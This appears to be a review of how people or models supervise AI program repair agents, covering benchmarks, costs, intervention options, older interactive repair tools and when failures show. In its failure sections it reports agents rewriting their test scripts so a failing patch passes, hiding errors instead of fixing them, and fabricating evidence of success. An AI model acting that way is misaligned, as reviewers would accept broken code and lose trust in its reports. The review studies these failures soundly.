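# Human intervention in automated program repair: when to step in and what guidance helps

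## Repair agents, their runs and the supervisor's options

Automated program repair uses software to produce bug fixes with little or no human work. Many of the best current tools are repair agents, in which a language model works in a loop, searching a codebase, editing it and running tests until it submits a patch (a proposed code change). The loop can run for dozens of steps without help. An agent that adopts a mistaken idea early can use its remaining steps pursuing it, and a person or a second model watching the work may then step in.

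A repair tool needs an oracle, which decides whether a program's behaviour is correct. The oracle can be a person or a formal specification, but it is usually a test suite, a set of tests that each pair an input with the output the developers expect. The failing tests show the bug, and the passing tests record behaviour that the fix must leave alone (Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, 2022). A test suite covers only the cases that somebody thought to write down, so a tool can produce an overfitting patch, which passes the available tests but does not correctly fix the bug.

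Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, users could not create a point with integer coordinates, because a check for imaginary coordinates wrongly raised an error. The developers fixed the check. A repair agent instead made the code skip it whenever evaluation was off. The error went away and the tests passed, but the library now accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it should reject.

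Such patches are fairly common. The benchmark runs only a few of each project's test files. Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests on the passing patches of three repair tools, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then used a language model to write new tests that might distinguish each patch from the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the fix. A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are incorrect.

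Early repair tools did not read bug reports. GenProg, one of the best known, searched over small edits. It deleted or replaced suspicious statements or inserted code copied from elsewhere in the program, kept the more promising variants, and repeated this until one passed every test or time ran out. Constraint-based tools worked out a condition that the repaired code had to meet and then built a small piece of code to meet it. Later tools learned common fixes from patches that people had written. Developers then turned to language models. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, sort 66 systems by what supplies the repair skill and what controls the process. Some developers trained a model further on repair tasks, some relied on a well-built prompt, and some placed the model inside a fixed sequence of stages. In an agent, the model chooses each next action,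 which makes supervision difficult because nobody knows beforehand how long the agent will work or where it will look.

### One run, step by step

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It consists of steps, and in each step the model writes some reasoning, takes an action and receives the result. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* has a typical set-up, in which the model can run shell commands, view and change files, and apply patches. It gets the output of each action before choosing the next.

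Take an invented example. A user of a calendar library reports that the program crashes on any monthly event that starts on 31 January.

1. The agent reads the issue and lists the project's files.
2. It searches for "monthly" and finds a function, `next_month`, which takes the date of one event and returns the date of the next.
3. It writes a short script that creates an event on 31 January and asks for the following one. The script crashes, because there is no 31 February. The agent has now reproduced the bug.
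4. It edits `next_month` so that the function returns the last day of the month whenever the day it wants does not exist.
5. It runs the script again, which prints 28 February, and then the project's test suite, which passes.
6. It submits the patch.

The patch is wrong because `next_month` counts from the previous event. The event after 28 February therefore falls on 28 March, and the series never returns to the 31st. No test in the suite checks dates more than one month ahead, so step 5 gives the same result as a correct fix would. A one-sentence instruction after step 4 to work out every date from the original start date might have been enough.

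A supervisor who watches live sees only the prefix, the part of the run completed so far. At the end of step 4, the prefix includes the issue, the agent's stated reasoning, its commands and their output, the current files, and the amount spent. It does not include the developers' eventual fix or any hidden tests that will be used to evaluate the patch. Someone who reads the finished log knows how the run ended, so step 4 looks like an obvious mistake to them. Some failures are visible in the prefix, such as a loop of identical commands, but a supervisor can spot the calendar error only by reading the edit and knowing how a monthly appointment should behave.

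### SWE-bench Verified and the resolve rate

Much of the research on repair agents takes its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, and OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Most of these are small jobs. Annotators estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

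The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the developers' fix, but it cannot see the tests. After the agent submits a patch, the benchmark runs the tests that the developers' fix turned from failing to passing and those that passed both before and after that fix. A patch must pass both groups to resolve the task. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that the agent's final patch resolves.

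Resolve rates have climbed quickly. GPT-4o reached 33.2% in August 2024. By September 2025 the top entry on the public leaderboard had reached 76.8%, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026). DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026. On FrontierCode 2.0, a harder benchmark that tests whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real project, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model as able to run ambiguous engineering work for days. Experiments on the agents of 2024 and 2025 therefore need careful reading, because their supervisors may have corrected mistakes that current models seldom make.

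The benchmark has also become less reliable. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks, which means that it had been trained on them. A model that scores 95.0% fails only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones, and memorization is one likely reason. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some of those have tests that check so little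 that an incomplete fix can pass.

For experiments on supervision, memorisation is probably the worse of these problems. A faulty test penalises runs with and without a supervisor alike, so comparing them is still informative, though noisier. But a model supervisor trained on the fix can pass it to the agent as advice, and that gain would not carry over to a new bug.

### Tokens and budgets

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and providers charge by the token. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites measurements in which an agent used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens on a coding task as a chat model uses in a single exchange. Agents use so many mainly because the software around the model resends the history of the run at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens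 over 50 steps and about 10 million over 100, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the reading. Providers charge less for text that the model has already processed and that they have cached, or stored. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $8 per million fresh input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones.

Whoever runs an agent normally sets a budget. Epoch AI allows 2 million uncached and 20 million cached tokens per task, tells the model after each step how much remains, and forces it to submit its current work once it passes either limit. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only in pathological cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. A loop is the clearest example of a runaway run, which keeps using steps and tokens without getting closer to a correct fix. A budget ends such a run only after the agent has used it up.

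How much an agent spends is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), which covers eight models with four runs per task, the most expensive run of a task generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Studies reviewed in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) found that failed attempts cost more than successful ones, with the extra tokens going to viewing the same files again, retrying, and continuing after a solution had already passed. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that a newer model cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode task at High effort and $44.70 at Max, but scored lower at Max than at the cheaper Xhigh setting. These averages do not justify stopping every expensive run, because a supervisor who applied a strict cut-off would also end some runs that were about to succeed.

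### What a supervisor can do

A supervisor is whoever watches a run and may step in, and an intervention is anything the supervisor does that changes the run's course. A run in progress has two valuable parts, the history that the model reads at each step and the files as the agent has changed them. The supervisor's options differ mainly in how they affect each part.

| Option | What it preserves | What it discards or costs |
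|---|---|---|
| Let it run | History, files, and the agent's chance to correct itself | More tokens and time, for nothing if the run is already lost |
| Advise | History and files | Some attention; possibly a sound line of work, if the advice is bad |
| Answer a question | History and files | The supervisor's time, and the agent's while it waits |
| Pause | History and files | Time only, unless the cache expires and the next step costs more |
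| Stop | The log, the files so far and the unspent budget | Any fix that the agent would still have found |
| Restart | The issue, and any lesson that the supervisor adds to the new prompt | History and edits, good and bad together |
| Edit the code | History and most of the agent's changes | The match between them: the history now describes code that has changed |
| Take over | The files, and whatever the log teaches | The agent's further work; a person's time to read in and finish |
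| Reject the patch | The codebase as it was before the run | The full cost of the run, apart from what the log teaches |

Supervisors can combine these options. A reviewer may reject a patch and restart the agent with the reason for the rejection, and a supervisor with saved copies of the history and files can return to step 3 of a run instead of step 1. Choosing between advising and restarting is often difficult, because advice leaves the old reasoning in the history, where the model reads it again at every later step. A restart removes that reasoning, but in the calendar example it would also discard a working script that reproduces the bug.

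### When to step in, and what to say

An intervention policy is a rule for when and how to intervene in a run, and its trigger is the signal that sets off an intervention. The best time to intervene may not be when failure looks most likely. Suppose that one run has a 30% chance of success if left alone and 35% with advice, while another has 60% alone and 90% with advice. The first run looks more in need of help, but advice raises its chance of success by only 5 percentage points, compared with 30 for the second. An intervention can also be a false alarm, meaning that the run would have done as well or better alone. False alarms take up the supervisor's attention and can push a sound run off course.

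Guidance is what the supervisor tells the agent: the location of the fault, its cause, a missing fact, or a plan. In the calendar run, "check the edge cases" would be correct but might achieve nothing, because the agent acts as if it has just handled one. "Count from the original start date" gives the agent the information it lacks.

The supervisor may be a person or a model. Franzen mentions one commercial arrangement in which a cheaper model consults Claude Fable 5.2 when it gets stuck. A model can read every step of every run, but a person who did so would lose much of the time the agent was meant to save. A trigger that suits a model reading each step may therefore be useless to a developer who looks in twice an hour. A developer's advice may also draw on knowledge that a model supervisor lacks, such as unrecorded details of what the software is for and what its users expect. Most recent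 experiments test model supervisors, so their results may not hold for people.

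## What people contributed to earlier repair tools

Before agents, people could contribute to automated repair mainly by stating what the program should do in cases the tests did not cover. Between 2014 and 2022, researchers built tools that collected this information from people. They also ran experiments on whether people fixed bugs better with a tool's patches than without them.

In their 2022 survey, Gao and colleagues report that the best Java tools correctly fixed just over 50 of the more than 400 real bugs in Defects4J. Success rates from that period are therefore a poor guide to how current agents perform. The findings about people are probably more relevant today, since developers still have to decide whether a patch that passes the tests is right.

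### Learn2fix: finding out what counts as the bug

In *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair*, Böhme, Geethal and Pham (2019) considered the case where a program has no test suite and one user has seen it fail on one input. That user may be unable to read the code but can usually tell a right output from a wrong one. Their tool, Learn2fix, shows the user other inputs with the program's outputs, and the user says whether the bug has appeared again in each. They published an extended version in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2023.

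The Learn2fix example is a function that takes the three sides of a triangle and returns 1 for equilateral, 2 for isosceles, 3 for scalene and 4 for impossible. The programmer tested for equilateral triangles with `a == b == c`, which C evaluates from left to right. It compares `a` with `b`, gets 1 if they are equal and 0 if not, and then compares that number with `c`. For sides 2, 2, 2, the final comparison is `1 == 2`, which is false, so the function returns 2 (isosceles). A user reports the mistake, and Learn2fix proceeds as follows.

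1. It generates similar inputs by making small changes to the failing one, such as adding 1 to a side, and runs the program on each. Of ten such inputs in the paper, three show the bug: the function calls 3, 3, 3 isosceles, and it calls 2, 2, 1 and 3, 3, 1 equilateral. Triples drawn at random would almost never show it.
2. It chooses which inputs to put to the user. Most generated inputs do not trigger the bug, so labelling them at random would waste the user's time. Learn2fix selects an input if its current oracle predicts a failure there. Otherwise it holds a vote among 20 temporary oracles, each trained on the real answers plus one made-up answer, and selects the input if at least half of them predict a failure.
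3. The user answers yes or no.
4. It learns a new oracle from all the answers so far. The oracle is a logical formula, built from simple comparisons between the inputs and the output, that is true of every failing example and of no passing one. In this case the ideal formula covers equilateral triangles that the function calls isosceles, and isosceles triangles with `c` equal to 1 that it calls equilateral.
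5. Once the user has answered a set number of questions, or ten minutes have passed, GenProg searches for a patch that passes all the labelled tests.

The extra tests rule out patches that the original report would have allowed. If 2, 2, 2 were the only test, GenProg could replace the faulty condition with `a == 2`, which gives the right answer for that triangle but introduces a new bug. This patch fails once 3, 3, 3 is in the suite.

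Step 5 requires more from the user than answers to the questions. A "yes, that is the bug" identifies an output as wrong, but GenProg also needs the right output, which Böhme and colleagues assumed the user would supply.

No users took part in the evaluation; the corrected version of each program answered the questions, up to a limit of 10, 20 or 30. The researchers used 552 programs from Codeflaws, a benchmark of 3,902 faulty programming-contest entries. They chose programs with a fixed number of numeric inputs and a numeric output because their formula learner could handle no others. For the median program, the learned oracle correctly classified 75% to 84% of the benchmark's hand-labelled tests, doing better with more questions. It correctly classified 76% to 80% of the failing tests, where extra questions made no significant difference.

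GenProg repaired fewer programs with Learn2fix's tests than with the benchmark's own training tests, but the patches it found were somewhat better. On average, patches built from the benchmark's tests failed 14.9% of a separate set of validation tests, compared with 13.8% for patches built from Learn2fix's tests after 10 questions, 10.1% after 20 and 10.3% after 30. Some of this improvement may be due to selection, because the averages cover only the programs GenProg repaired, and the harder ones may have dropped out as the test suites grew. The simulated user also never made a mistake. A real user who misjudged one output could have led the formula learner to a wrong formula, because it assumes that every label is correct.

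ROSE, a tool described in *A Quick Repair Facility for Debugging* (2022), needs even less preparation. The developer pauses the program in a debugger where something looks wrong and briefly describes the problem. ROSE then suggests repairs without a test suite.

### Questions that remove patches

Learn2fix collects a person's answers before any patch exists. A person can also answer questions after a tool has produced several patches that all pass the tests, as Gao and Roychoudhury (2020) proposed in a two-page position paper, *Interactive Patch Generation and Suggestion*. The 2022 survey repeats their example.

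The example is a bug in FFmpeg, a library for processing audio and video. The program computes the space left in a block of memory as `frame_end - frame - 3`, which is one too many, so it can write past the end of the block. A repair tool might offer three patches that subtract 4, 5 or 6 instead. All three stop the failing test from crashing. If the block has 12 places, the patches produce 8, 7 and 6, and the developer is asked what the value should be. If the developer answers 8, only the patch that subtracts 4 remains. The other two also prevent the overflow, but they would reject some valid files.

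Gao and Roychoudhury reasoned that developers find it easier to judge a value than to work out everything a patch does. The survey adds that a tool can ask fewer questions by consulting the developer only about inputs on which the candidate programs produce different outputs. At most one of those outputs can be right, so every answer removes at least one patch.

The position paper contains no experiment. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid*, built and tested a similar tool called InPaFer, a plugin for the Eclipse programming environment. It generates three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a method needs changing, whether a line should run during the failing test, and whether a variable should take a particular value. In one bug from a mathematics library, two wrong patches make the failing test run a line that sets the result to zero, while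 the correct patch edits a loop in another method. A developer who says the line should not run removes both wrong patches.

To find out how many questions this takes, Liang and colleagues pooled 8,654 patches that 13 repair tools produced for 85 bugs. A program picked questions at random and took the answers from the fixed code. It needed about three questions per bug, and for 42 of the 85 bugs the answers removed all the wrong patches and none of the correct ones. For another 20 bugs, InPaFer could not form any useful questions, mostly because the patches changed the same place and behaved alike.

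They then gave four bugs to 30 computer science students and allowed 30 minutes for each. For each bug, ten students worked without patches, ten had the patches, and ten had the patches and InPaFer's questions. The last three columns show how many of the ten students in each group fixed the bug.

| Bug | Correct patches among the candidates | No patches | Patches only | Patches and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
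| 1 | 3 of 26 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 of 48 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 8 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 of 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | | 24 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

Students with InPaFer also took 25% less time on average than those without patches, and 28% less than those with patches only. All ten students without patches fixed bug 4, compared with five of those given 24 useless patches and nine of those who could also rule out the patches by answering InPaFer's questions. Bug 3 had no correct patch either, but its wrong patches contained partly correct code, and students did better with them than without. Because the results varied this much across four bugs, the overall averages are unreliable.

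In the simulation, questions about variable values removed the most patches. The students found these questions the least useful, partly because they couldn't tell which run a question referred to when a method ran many times in one test. They preferred questions about whether a line should run. Some students also answered wrongly and lost the correct patch, and the plugin's only remedy was to clear all the answers and start again.

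The 2021 version by Liang, Ji and colleagues reports the same main gains and explains why a tool might be allowed to produce many wrong patches. Together, the 13 tools produced a correct patch for 76 bugs, while the best single tool did so for 34. If a person can rule out the extra wrong patches by answering a few questions, the tools can propose more patches that are less certain to be correct.

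A fixed set of questions can still miss what separates the correct patch from the others. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the questions with a table of the values that relevant variables take under the buggy program and under each patch. In one example, a statistical function multiplies two sample sizes of 1,500 together and then multiplies the result by 3,001. The product is too large for the integer type, so it wraps round to a negative number, and the function tries to take its square root. One repair tool produced 33 patches that passed the tests. The table shows the negative value next to the large one it came from, which points to the correct patch, one that changes the number type. In a study with 28 participants, the table raised the success rate by 8% over InPaFer and cut the time by a third.

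### How patches helped and misled people

Offering a patch without such support had mixed effects. In the first well-known experiment, in 2014, Tao and colleagues gave people patches from GenProg and another tool, PAR, as debugging aids. According to Liang and colleagues' summary, participants fixed bugs correctly more often with a high-quality patch and less often with a low-quality one.

Showing developers a correct patch among wrong ones may not help them. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, asked two groups of developers to repair C programs and told both which line was faulty. One group also received five patches for that line, one of them correct. That group was no faster and produced no more correct fixes. Its members still had to understand the bug and work out how each patch related to the original code, which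 takes up much of the time in debugging.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, ran a broader comparison in which twenty graduate students, some with industry experience, each tried to fix the same eight Defects4J bugs within four hours. There were five groups of four. One group had no help, another had a list of suspicious lines, and the other three each had reports from a different repair tool (PraPR, SimFix or ACS). The reports listed the suspicious code, the edits already tried and any patch that passed the tests.

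The tools helped people fix bugs they otherwise missed. For two of the eight bugs, nobody in the unaided group or the group with suspicious lines found a fix, but some participants fixed one with SimFix's report and the other with PraPR's. The bug fixed with PraPR's report needed only a deletion. Such fixes are rare, and the researchers suggest that people tend not to think of them, while PraPR routinely tries deletions.

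The help did not raise the total number of correct fixes. The unaided group produced 18 patches that passed the tests, and 17 were correct. The group given suspicious lines submitted 16 correct patches out of 23, the PraPR group 15 out of 23, and the SimFix group 15 out of 29. With four people in each group, differences of one or two correct patches mean little, but the drop in the share of correct patches is larger, from 94% without help to between 52% and 70% with it.

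Most of the harm came from wrong patches. When a report contained a correct patch, 28 of the 31 patches that participants submitted were correct. When it contained only wrong patches, 23% were correct, and when it contained no patch, 11 of 15 were. Zhang and colleagues also had participants judge the tools' patches directly. The participants recognised 21 of 23 correct patches but only 5 of 21 wrong ones, even though they knew beforehand that the patches might be wrong and spent longer on the wrong ones (10.3 minutes on average, against 7.3).

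A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (2024), Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun compared people who debugged without a patch with people who were given a wrong patch that passed the tests. According to Wang, Zhao and colleagues, the wrong patch lowered the success rate by 65%.

### What developers were willing to supply

All these designs assume that developers will answer questions and read patches. Noller and Gao (2021), in *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*, surveyed 103 software practitioners about this. Of these, 72% were willing to review automatically generated patches, but the same share would look at no more than five before losing interest, and another 22% would stop at ten. Most would wait no more than an hour for results, which is understandable because 82% said they usually fix a bug themselves within two hours.

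When asked what they could give a tool, 69% of respondents said additional tests and 71% said assertions, which are statements in the code that must hold when it runs. Fewer (59%) said they could write a logical constraint that describes correct behaviour. 58% would label generated examples as right or wrong, as Learn2fix requires, but typically no more than ten, which is fewer than the 20 at which Learn2fix's patches stopped improving. When describing their ideal tool in their own words, 71 of the 103 wanted little interaction after the initial input, and only three imagined a long exchange. Few of the respondents can have used such tools for long, so they may have misjudged their own patience.

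Noller and Gao also tested five repair tools on 60 bugs in C programs. Following limits that developers had set, they gave each tool one hour per bug and counted a correct patch only if it was among the first ten. They ran four of the tools with and without the exact line of the developers' fix. With the line, GenProg tried 78% of its possible patches instead of 4%, but it still found no correct patch. The other three tools gained at most two correct patches, so the location alone was clearly not enough for these tools. The fifth tool, CPR, always needs the location and also takes a constraint from the user on how the program must behave. It found correct patches for eight bugs, more than any other tool, though it also searches differently, so the constraint may not fully explain the result.

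### What carries over to agents

People can still settle a question of intent quickly if they have a concrete case to judge. In the calendar example, a supervisor who asked the user "Should a monthly event that starts on 31 January fall on 28 March?" would expose the mistake in seconds, and the user would not need to know Python. The survey's rule for choosing questions also applies when several runs produce different patches. The inputs worth showing to a person are those for which the patches give different results.

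The experiments also give a reason to step in before the agent submits its patch. Zhang and colleagues' participants accepted most of the wrong patches, and a reviewer who sees only a finished patch that passes the tests is in the same position. Asking reviewers what the program should do before showing them the patch might prevent some of these mistakes, though none of these studies tested that order with an agent.

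Other parts of the older designs are no longer needed. Users of the early tools had to express every expectation as a test, a constraint or a label. An agent can act on a sentence of advice, so a person only needs to supply what the issue omits. An agent can also ask a person questions during a run, whereas the older tools had no comparable run to interrupt. Learn2fix gathered its answers before the search for a patch began, and InPaFer gathered them after the search had ended, often overnight. GenProg's search had no line of reasoning that a supervisor could follow or correct. The early studies therefore contain no evidence on when to interrupt an agent, or on how often an interruption would spoil a run that was going well.

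## How repair runs go wrong and when it becomes visible

It is hard to know when to interrupt an agent, because many failed runs look normal long after the mistake that caused the failure, and some look normal to the end.

### Locating, repairing and verifying

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, examined 150 SWE-bench Verified issues on which at least one of three tools had failed. Two of the tools, OpenHands and Tools + Claude, are agents, while the third, Agentless, takes the model through a fixed sequence of stages. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Two annotators coded each case independently. Because a single issue can go wrong in several ways, they found 342 failures across the 150 issues. They sorted these into three phases: locating the fault, repairing it, and iterating and verifying (running tests, reading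 the results and revising the patch).

Repair tools often fail to locate a fault because they follow a plausible clue. In one SymPy issue, the crash occurred in `radsimp.py`, so the tool changed that file to handle an empty input. The fault was in another file, which should not have passed on the empty input. A tool can also fail at the repair itself by writing a patch that hides a symptom. In a run on Django, a web framework, the agent wrapped a failing line in code that ignores any error. This stopped the crash but left the conflict that caused it.

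Agentless mostly failed early, and 51.3% of its failed issues contained a location error. About half of the two agents' failed issues contained an error in iterating and verifying. That phase accounted for 27% of OpenHands' failures on easy tasks and 64% on hard ones.

The annotators also attributed about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the environment, such as a test suite that the agent could not get running. Missing knowledge is probably the easiest of these for a supervisor to fix. In one case, a single sentence would have corrected an agent that passed security settings to a PostgreSQL database client as command-line arguments, when the client reads them from environment variables. Flawed reasoning is probably harder to fix because the agent may already have the facts it needs.

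Repairs often fail even when the agent changes the right files. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found that 59% to 81% of failed patches, depending on the agent and benchmark, changed every file that the developers' fix changed. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 12 tasks that none of 19 agents had solved, although each needed only a short fix to a single file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. Its usual mistake was to make the change in the wrong part of the program's design. For example, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on some high-resolution screens, and a bug made it save the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time a user reloaded the figure. The agent edited four display files to prevent the doubling, while the developers changed three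 lines so that the library saved the original value.

### Four failures that develop during a run

**Repetitive editing** means that the agent keeps producing nearly the same patch, perhaps with a variable renamed, without fixing the defect. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe a run on the astronomy library Astropy in which an agent using GPT-4 edited the code at its first step, then alternated between edits and runtime errors until it stopped after 32 steps. Another agent also took 32 steps on that task, but it read the code first and eventually got a test to pass. Software can catch the simplest loops. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts consecutive calls with the same tool and the same arguments, and sends the agent a reminder when the count reaches a threshold. That check would miss a patch with one renamed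 variable, because the arguments would differ.

**Misread output.** Liu and colleagues saw agents conclude that a fix worked when the test output had not changed or plainly reported a failure. Agents can also misread other command output. In an example from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent trying to create a shared directory received the message `sudo: not found`. This meant only that `sudo`, a program for running commands as an administrator, was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the directory in the wrong place.

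**Weakened tests.** In one Django run, the first patch failed the agent's test script. The agent rewrote the script instead of debugging the patch, explaining that the new version would "better match real Django usage".

**Lost objectives.** In another Django run, the agent correctly identified the database error in the issue, but then ran into an unrelated setup error and worked on that instead. More often, agents lose track of their own edits and try to replace text they have already changed.

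### Is a long run a failing run?

Loops make some failed runs very long. Liu and colleagues report that issues where flawed reasoning led to persistent loops took about 3.5 times as many steps as successful ones. With OpenHands, 80% of successful runs ended within 25 rounds, but it took 54 rounds for 80% of failed runs to end. Majgaonkar and colleagues compared three agents on two benchmarks and found that failed runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones.

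Hard tasks take longer even when the agent succeeds, and none of these comparisons allows for that, so they don't justify worrying about every run that passes a certain length. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined this with 9,374 runs, in which 19 agents each attempted nearly all of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When they compared each agent's failures with its own successes, the failures were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. They then compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks, and averaged 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

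The second comparison is also weak because it is between different agents, and the stronger ones may simply work more thoroughly. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the data cannot be used to test whether an agent's long attempts at a task fail more often than its short ones. Length alone is therefore weak evidence of failure, and a fixed cut-off would mostly pick out hard tasks.

When every agent faced the same tasks, the timing of edits was more informative. Agents that waited longer before their first edit resolved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing resolved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent more of their steps testing also tended to do better (0.50), although one resolved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag runs with premature edits. However, each agent behaved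 much the same on simple and complex tasks, so these correlations mainly separate strong agents from weak ones. If an agent always edits early, they do not show that an early edit is a bad sign in a particular run.

### From the mistake to the first visible sign

Zhao and colleagues measured the delay directly in 1,184 failed runs by seven models, mostly from 2025. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and many were not repairs. A language model drafted labels for each run, then two people read the whole run and settled three points.

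- The *decisive error* is the mistake that determined the failure. It need not be the first mistake in the run.
- The *point of no return* is the step after which the annotators saw no correct recovery.
- The *first visible failure* is the first outward sign that something has gone wrong, such as an error message.

The median steps were 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27. Within individual runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step. This is a better guide to how long a supervisor has to act than the five-step difference between the first two medians, because subtracting medians does not give the typical gap within a run. There was no gap in 39% of runs, while in 239 runs it exceeded ten steps.

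One agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong directory, and it wrote every page there. No error message appeared until step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the directory was not a repository.

These labels depend on the judgment of people who already knew how the run ended. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used a more direct method on SWE-bench Verified repairs. They took a failed run, restored the files to their state after a given step, gave the agent its history up to that step, and let it continue many times with the steps it had left. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success at that step,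 and repeating this at different steps shows where the chance fell. They did this for 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, with an average of 331 continuations per run. They chose tasks that the model had solved in two to six of eight attempts, because the method can't detect a fall in the chance of success if the model had almost no chance to begin with.

The decisive step, defined as the one with the largest drop in the success rate of continuations, came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. In one Matplotlib run, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded after step 5 and none of 32 after step 6. At step 6, the agent ran a harmless file search but also decided that the fault lay in a different class. A supervisor who checked only commands and edits would have seen nothing wrong.

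Shen and colleagues defined the point of no return as the earliest step from which they could be confident that the chance stayed below 15%. It came a median of six steps after the decisive step. They also recorded the first explicit failure signal, such as a traceback or a failing test, after the agent's first edit. This signal came before the point of no return in only 16 of the 47 runs. It came after that point in 24 runs, and 7 runs had no signal. Among the 40 runs with a signal, it came a median of 23 steps after the decisive step.

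In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss in the agent's chance of success. On one SymPy task, 6 of 8 continuations succeeded after step 5, and the chance then gradually disappeared over more than twenty steps as the agent pursued a wrong theory about one function. Such a run may have no single step that can be called the mistake. When Shen and colleagues had four language models mark the first mistake in each failed run, the agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps. A human annotator did somewhat better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 marked steps that the researchers tested. Zhao and colleagues' annotators labelled something slightly different and agreed well with one another, but their exact step numbers should be read with some caution for the same reason.

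In both experiments, the "point of no return" applies to an agent working alone. Shen and colleagues' continuations received no advice, and 31% of them failed because they ran out of steps. A run past this point might still succeed if a supervisor supplied the right diagnosis.

### Mistakes that agents recover from

A mistake alone is not enough reason to step in, since Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Successful and failed runs differed more in how the agent reacted to errors. The agent responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before the point of no return. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed recovery attempts took 12. A supervisor may therefore learn more from the agent's first few steps after an error message than from the message itself.

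Recovery also depends on what the environment reports. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, general computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. Agents working on software engineering often failed to notice their errors but recovered anyway, because test results and error messages exposed what their reasoning had missed. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning, so a supervisor who corrects only the invalid action may leave its cause in place.

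Agents seldom stop once a run is lost. Only 18% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied ended soon after the point of no return. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mainly kept repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after that point. In 26%, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually from the point of no return onwards, so a confident final report is weak evidence that the repair worked.

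Zhao and colleagues also asked a second model to judge unfinished runs without knowing how they ended. At best, it identified 28.8% of the runs that had passed the point of no return. It did so when given the task's main requirements, compared with 18.2% when given only the task's name. Some failures, like the calendar error, can be seen only by checking the run against a requirement.

### What the models of 2026 still get wrong

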